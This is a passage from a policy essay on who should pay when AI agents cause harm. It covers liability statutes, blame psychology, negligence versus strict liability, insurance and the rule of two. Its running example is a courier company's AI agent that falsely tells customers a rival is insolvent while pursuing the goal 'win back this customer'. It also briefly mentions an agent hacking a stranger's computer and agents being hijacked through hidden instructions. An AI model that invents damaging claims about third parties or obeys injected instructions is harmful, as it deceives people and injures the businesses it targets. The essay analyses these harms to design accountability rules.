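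The draft places this liability on the developer, whereas Ferguson's comparison with a tool suggests placing it on whoever was using the agent. OpenAI was both developer and user in the Hugging Face case, so the choice made no difference there, but it would matter a great deal to the courier's rival. The developer is usually richer and can correct the model for every customer at once. However, the courier company decided what its agent could reach, and it would have less reason to restrict the agent if the law held only the developer liable. The outcome would also depend on whether "actions" included a false letter and whether victims could recover purely financial losses.

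Representative Lori Trahan's separate draft, the CLAIM Act, has a similar aim. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Because reasonable care would not excuse developers, they could not use foreseeability or autonomy as a defence. California's bill was roughly the same in May 2025, before the amendments.

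### Whether the excuse works on ordinary people

A defence that fails in law can still influence a jury, a newspaper or a customer. Ferguson assumes that it does when he complains about humanlike language. Psychologists have tested related ideas since at least 2020, and their results only partly support him.

In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for $432,500, amid publicity that treated the machine as the artist. An early study, *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine, Rand and colleagues, 2020), found that people who saw AI as more humanlike assigned it more responsibility. The researchers then gave participants accounts of a fictional artwork that described the AI either as a tool or as an agent. When the AI was described as an agent, participants assigned less responsibility to the artist who used it and more to the technologist who built it. If this carries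 over to harm, calling the courier company's agent autonomous would reduce the responsibility people assign to the company and increase what they assign to the developer.

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested blame for wrongdoing more directly, in three studies using scenarios based on real incidents. People blamed an AI system more when they thought it had a more humanlike mind. In one experiment, Joo created this impression by giving the system a name, an age, a height and a hobby. This description reduced the company's share of the blame when participants had to divide it among everyone involved, but when they rated each party separately, the company received as much blame as it did without the description.

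A jury that assigns percentages of fault does something very like Joo's division task, in which the company benefited. California's section 1714.46 allows only a person or entity to receive a share of fault, which prevents the jury from assigning any to the AI. This may be the section's most useful effect. A jury that decides only whether the company was careless does something closer to the separate rating, in which the description made no difference.

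Other experiments compare an algorithm with a human, rather than two descriptions of the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson, Arnestad and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies, with more than 3,900 people, that used cases of sex discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and thought the company less legally liable. This was because they did not suspect an algorithm of prejudice. The company benefited because the system seemed *unlike* a person, which is the opposite of what Ferguson fears.

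*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) reports a similar result from eight experiments on products and services that had harmed customers. Consumers reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm, rather than an employee, made the error. This difference was smaller when the algorithm seemed human or was described as one that learns. A company that gives its agent a first name and a personality may therefore lose some of this leniency.

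Participants in all these studies read short scenarios, whereas jurors hear evidence for days and receive instructions from a judge. None of the scenarios involved an agent that broke into a stranger's computer, and jurors may be less forgiving of that. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, the jury consultant Monroy warns companies that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards.

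The excuse may have its largest effect before any harm occurs. Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so lying could earn them more. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they delegated the reporting to a machine and had to give it explicit rules. Only 12% to 16% were honest when they could set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them get a false report without asking for one.

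"Win back this customer" is a goal of that kind. The employee who typed it may have wanted nothing improper, but one who would not have minded a lie could have typed the same words. California's ban stops the company from blaming the agent afterwards, but it does not make the instruction more specific, and the company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen how the agent would carry it out.

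## Arguments that the separation helps or hinders accountability

California's ban takes one excuse away from defendants, but the rival still needs a rule that makes the courier company pay. Legislators could supply one by making whoever controls an AI agent responsible for its outputs, even if no one wrote or chose them. This could help victims and make companies more careful. It could also lead companies to treat serious wrongs as a routine business expense, and encourage them to control and know as little as possible.

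### What becomes easier

Claimants usually have to prove that somebody chose to do wrong or was careless. With an AI agent, most of the evidence is in the company's files, and sometimes nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted as it did. Control is easier to prove, using records such as an account, a contract and a list of permissions. If control is enough for liability, victims should win more often and at less cost.

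Ramakrishnan thinks this exaggerates the difficulty of negligence claims. Courts can judge a developer's testing without tracing how its model produced a sentence, just as they judge human mistakes without neuroscience. They also relax the rules of proof when those rules would defeat a whole class of deserving claimants. For example, if a manufacturer failed to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning.

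The search for fault can also be useful to the public. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a model a day before Google's. A claimant who only had to prove control would have less reason to look for such evidence, though some would still look for it in the hope of punitive damages.

Under a rule based on control, legislators also do not have to decide what an AI system is. Compensation requires a defendant with legal personality, and the operator already has it. In philosophy, the independent researcher Luke Walton similarly argues in *The Decision No One Authored* (2026) that who is responsible for a system's use does not depend on whether the system is conscious. If it were conscious, people would owe it new duties, but whoever put it to use would still be responsible for that use.

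Alexander and colleagues doubt that the law can treat every future system as an object, and they expect problems when people want to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance. Those questions hardly affect who pays for the harm caused by a false letter.

Under this rule, an operator can owe an author's duties without having an author's rights. The courier company has a weak claim to the rights because it wrote nothing, but its control may be enough to justify the duties.

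Ramakrishnan worries that strict liability would discourage useful activity. Developers capture only part of their models' benefit to society, so they might withhold some valuable models if they had to pay for every harm. Negligence law lets courts limit liability in such cases. This concern matters less for a sales letter, because the sender gets nearly all of the benefit.

The main economic argument is that making whoever controls an agent pay for the harm it causes should reduce that harm, but only if the controller bears enough of the loss. Companies take more care when they have to pay for harm they could have prevented, and the controller can prevent some of the agent's harm.

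### Three controllers and one precaution

Suppose that monitoring the courier company's agent costs $5,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $200,000 loss from 5% to 1%. The expected loss falls from $10,000 to $2,000, so the monitoring prevents $8,000 of expected harm and is worth buying. A company that bears part of the loss saves only that share of the $8,000, so it pays for the monitoring only if its share is more than 62.5%.

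Now suppose the courier company, the developer and an outside firm that connected the model to the company's mailbox all had some control, and each must bear a third of the loss. None of them will pay $5,000 to save $2,667, so the rival still faces the 5% risk. The table compares this with other arrangements.

| What the company would bear | Its yearly saving from monitoring | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|
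| The whole loss | $8,000 | Yes |
| A third of the loss | $2,667 | No |
| The whole loss, but it has only $100,000 | $4,000 | No |
| Nothing beyond a fixed insurance premium | $0 | No |
| A premium that falls in line with the risk | $8,000 | Yes |

Joint and several liability lets the rival collect the whole loss from whichever company can pay. This does not change the incentive on its own, because the company that pays can recover two-thirds from the others. The incentive changes if courts divide the final bill by fault. If only the courier company could have monitored the agent, a court might leave it with 80% of the loss, and the company would then save $6,400 by monitoring. Yao wants courts to use the log of instructions and steps to find where an agent departed from its task, which would help them divide the bill. But a company must decide whether to buy monitoring before it knows how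 a court would divide a loss.

The law can remove that uncertainty by naming one party in advance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule of *exclusive liability*. Victims can sue only the named party, but that party can generally still claim against other companies in the supply chain. The named party would buy the monitoring if it expected to recover less than 37.5% of the loss from the others.

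The companies could also solve the problem by contract. If each paid a third of the monitoring cost, about $1,667, each would be $1,000 better off. Or one company could agree to bear every loss in return for a fee. Putting all losses on the courier company leads to the right precaution here, though it may look harsh, because the company can monitor its own agent. If the developer hosted the agent and kept the only logs, the same contract would remove the developer's reason to check them.

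### When negligence law is enough

US judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, an approach known as the Hand formula after the judge who set it out. Monitoring costs the courier company $5,000 and prevents $8,000 of expected harm, so failing to monitor is careless. If the company was the only careless party, it bears the whole loss, and if it does monitor, it owes nothing even when something still goes wrong. Ordinary negligence law therefore gives the company enough reason to buy monitoring.

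For this to work, the court has to know that the precaution existed and roughly what it cost. The rival must be able to prove that monitoring would have prevented the harm, and the law must let the rival recover a purely financial loss, which US negligence law often does not. If all three companies could have monitored the agent and none did, negligence law may also split the loss three ways, which brings back the original problem.

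Negligence law also leaves the last $2,000 of expected harm with the rival, which affects whether companies use agents at all. Suppose the agent saves the courier company $6,000 a year compared with a salesperson who would cause no such harm. After paying for monitoring, the company is $1,000 ahead, so it uses the agent even though the agent costs the rival an average of $2,000. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for that harm too. Using the agent would then lose it $1,000 a year, so it would keep the salesperson.

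Gabriel Weil uses this kind of reasoning to argue for strict liability for developing the most advanced AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find it careless to release a system whose remaining risk is too high, as it can with a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to take. That reply applies well to developers of powerful models, but a jury would rarely find a small firm careless merely for using a common tool.

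Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better than strict liability when the possible harm exceeds what the defendant owns. In his example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. The safer way carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the more profitable way carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, an accident ruins the developer either way, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release improves the developer's chance of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care.

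In the courier example this advantage is small. If negligence law makes a careless company pay for every loss and a careful one for none, a company has a financial reason to monitor once it has more than $100,000, compared with $125,000 under strict liability. A company with $10,000, like Winback LLC, would not buy the monitoring under either rule.

### What contracts and insurers do

Contracts between AI companies and their business customers are mostly private, so there is little public evidence on how they divide losses, but they do not all do so in the same way. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that some sellers of generative AI already promise to cover certain customer losses, and cites a Microsoft commitment from 2023. JPMorgan's terms, by contrast, leave its customers to bear the losses its agent causes.

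For years most business insurance policies did not mention AI, and insurers paid for AI-related losses under ordinary cover. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers are now ending this "silent" cover because one faulty system can produce thousands of identical claims and they have little loss history to base prices on. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm "arising out of" generative AI.

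Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives the definition used in those forms, which covers any model trained on data that can create content or responses. That is broad enough to include agents. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the forms. Trout and colleagues say that regulators have approved more than 80% of such AI exclusions so far. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* reports that some insurers go further and exclude any claim that involves AI.

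A standard general liability policy usually covers some claims for defamation, so it might have paid for the courier company's false letter. The new exclusion would remove that cover. A company with enough money to pay the claim would then have a strong reason to monitor its agent, since it would bear the loss itself, but a small company might never pay the rival.

Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers were dividing the market by type of failure. Munich Re, for example, concentrates on models whose performance declines over time, while Armilla emphasises invented answers. The comparison relies on insurers' public statements, so it does not show whether they would pay a particular claim. According to Trout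 and colleagues, AI-specific policies offer up to $50 million of cover but are expensive and often narrow. The courier company needs far less than $50 million, so its main problems are price and scope.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to charge less for agents that do well in regular tests, as in the last row of the table. One safeguard they mention is the "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three powers: reading untrusted material, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making major internal changes. The courier company's agent probably had all three. Removing one would make it harder for an outsider to hijack the agent through hidden instructions, but would not stop the agent from making up a claim about insolvency.

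Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in this market growing, but the report's survey results suggest that premiums do not yet reflect how well companies supervise their agents. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in a separate survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

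Insurers may also refuse to cover failures that begin in the developer's model. Three developers supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding such losses for now, but admit that without good logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's settings caused a loss. The courier company and its insurer could then have the same dispute over control that the liability rule was meant to avoid.

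### Giving up control and not looking

If liability follows control and companies can choose how much control to keep, they can reduce their liability by keeping less. Ramakrishnan finds this weakness in proposals for vicarious liability. Once a user downloads a model and runs it independently, the model no longer acts for its developer, just as a charity that trains a young person is not liable for what he does in a later job.

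Publishing a model's weights also makes evidence harder to find. A developer that hosts its model can log what users do with it, but a criminal who runs a downloaded copy may leave no record of which model he used. A developer may therefore be less likely to face a successful claim if it publishes the weights, even though this is the riskier form of release. This is true under both negligence and strict liability, but under negligence, choosing the riskier release without a good reason can itself count as careless.

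Legislators could answer part of the objection by treating power that a company gave up or never used as control. The EU's new product rules do this with the ability to supply updates. Under this approach, the courier company could not escape responsibility by leaving its agent unmonitored, because it could have monitored it. The approach is harder to apply to a developer whose published model someone else has altered. Ramakrishnan is unsure whether victims should have a claim against the developer if a stranger removed its safeguards, since such claims might make publishing models too expensive.

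Companies may also avoid learning about risks, because the tests that help a developer prove it took care can also prove that it knew of the danger. Under strict liability, ignorance would no longer protect a company from paying compensation, but test results could still help victims prove that the model caused their harm, or win punitive damages. Trout and colleagues describe a similar problem in cyber insurance, where companies bury investigation findings for fear of creating evidence against themselves. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability cannot replace regulation, and wants government bodies or independent experts to check that developers investigate their models' risks.

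### Compensation without condemnation

Convictions, fraud findings and punitive damages all depend on someone having done wrong. A rule that assumes no person originated the output seems to imply that nobody did wrong. The company pays without a court finding that it was dishonest or reckless. That may make the rule a weaker deterrent, because studies that Ramakrishnan cites found that the reputational damage from a lawsuit deters companies more than the financial loss.

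The concession is unnecessary, because the rule does not depend on who originated the output. The claimant can still allege that the company released the agent recklessly. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer that admitted it could not reduce a serious danger, but released the model anyway, would invite punitive damages. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead argued that they had taken reasonable precautions.

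In practice, victims may settle for the easier claim. If the rival can collect $200,000 by proving control, it has little reason to spend money proving that a manager had seen the agent lie in tests. Regulators and prosecutors would then have to pursue the more serious wrongdoing themselves.

### Paying for a decision and justifying it

An injured person may be owed more than payment. Walton imagines a recruiter who reviews a shortlist that an AI system has ranked. The firm trained the system on its old hiring records to predict "high performers". The recruiter can override any ranking, and the firm can name her as the person who decided. But she never considered what makes someone a good hire, because the old records and the choice of what to predict had determined that before she saw the list.

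Walton distinguishes control over the system's operation from authorship of the standard of judgement it applies. Unlike an author in copyright law, the recruiter need not write anything to be an author in this sense. But an author must have decided that the standard was right for this decision and be prepared to answer for it. That person may be someone higher up, but in the example nobody at the firm or the software company considered whether the standard suited this job.

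Walton borrows the philosopher David Shoemaker's distinction between *attributability*, which means that an act is connected to a person in a way that makes it theirs, and *answerability*, which means that the person can be asked for reasons. Matthias's responsibility gap is a shortage of people closely enough connected to the outcome. The hiring case has plenty of such people, but none of them exercised the judgement they are supposed to explain. Walton thinks the blame then falls on the recruiter because she is junior and easy to replace. In this she is much like the human in Elish's moral crumple zone, except that she has plenty of control.

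*Meaningful human control* is a standard that began in the debate over autonomous weapons. On the leading account, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, a system is under such control only if it responds to the relevant moral reasons and its behaviour traces back to someone who understands it. If the old hiring records contain a biased idea of merit, the system is not responding to the right reasons, so defenders of the standard can reply that the firm lacks meaningful control as well.

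Walton replies with the example of a system that ranks customer complaints by how likely they are to escalate. Everyone accepts its definition of escalation, but the operator follows the ranking without deciding how reliable a prediction must be before she acts on it. The example shows that a standard can be correct even though nobody has examined it. It is less clear that anyone has grounds to object if the ranking is right and harms no one.

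Zeiser's 2024 work on hiring systems sets a more practical test. On Walton's account, Zeiser holds that a decision belongs to the person who makes it if it reflects her values, so she must be able to understand and endorse the values built into the system. Walton considers this too weak because someone can later endorse a standard she never thought about. But a regulator can check whether the recruiter knew what the system predicted and had authority to reject it, while it is hard for anyone to check whether she exercised judgement. Other philosophers doubt that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard thinks existing practices of holding people responsible can adapt to AI, and Peter Königs thinks the supposed harms of a gap are overstated.

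The objection is strongest for decisions about people. A rejected job applicant may have no claim for damages and may mainly want to know why the firm rejected her. An explanation would add less when the courier company's agent falsely states that a rival is insolvent, because nobody can justify that statement. The rival mainly needs a correction and compensation, although the company should still be able to say who decided to let the agent send letters that nobody had checked.

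### The alternatives

German judges have taken a simpler approach by treating an AI output as the operator's own statement. This requires no new statute, avoids the question of whether an agent can commit a wrong, and puts the whole loss on one company, which then has a reason to monitor. But a careful courier company would usually still owe no damages, and treating the statement as the company's own encourages it to claim a speaker's rights.

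Alexander and colleagues distinguish two ways of making the agent itself a legal person. A *fictional* person, such as a company, exists because the law created it, and legislators can shape it as they like. A person with *legal identity*, such as a human being, has rights that the law recognises rather than invents. Only a fictional person would be a tool for paying victims, and its funding would limit how well it worked. If the courier company had to put $200,000 of its own money into such an entity, it would buy the monitoring because it could lose the full amount. If it put in $10,000, monitoring would save it only $400 a year.

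A compensation fund, one form of the no-fault schemes Mukherjee and Chang suggest, would pay victims without requiring them to find a responsible company. This would help most when the operator is bankrupt or nobody can trace the agent. The US nuclear industry provides a model for very large losses. According to Trout and colleagues, ordinary insurance covers about the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, the industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backs both.

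For smaller harms, the difficulty is how to pay for the fund. If every operator paid the same levy, the courier company would save nothing by monitoring, as under a fixed insurance premium. The fund could charge careful operators less, but it would then have to inspect their agents as an insurer does. It could also pay the rival and then recover the money from the courier company, provided the law made the company liable.
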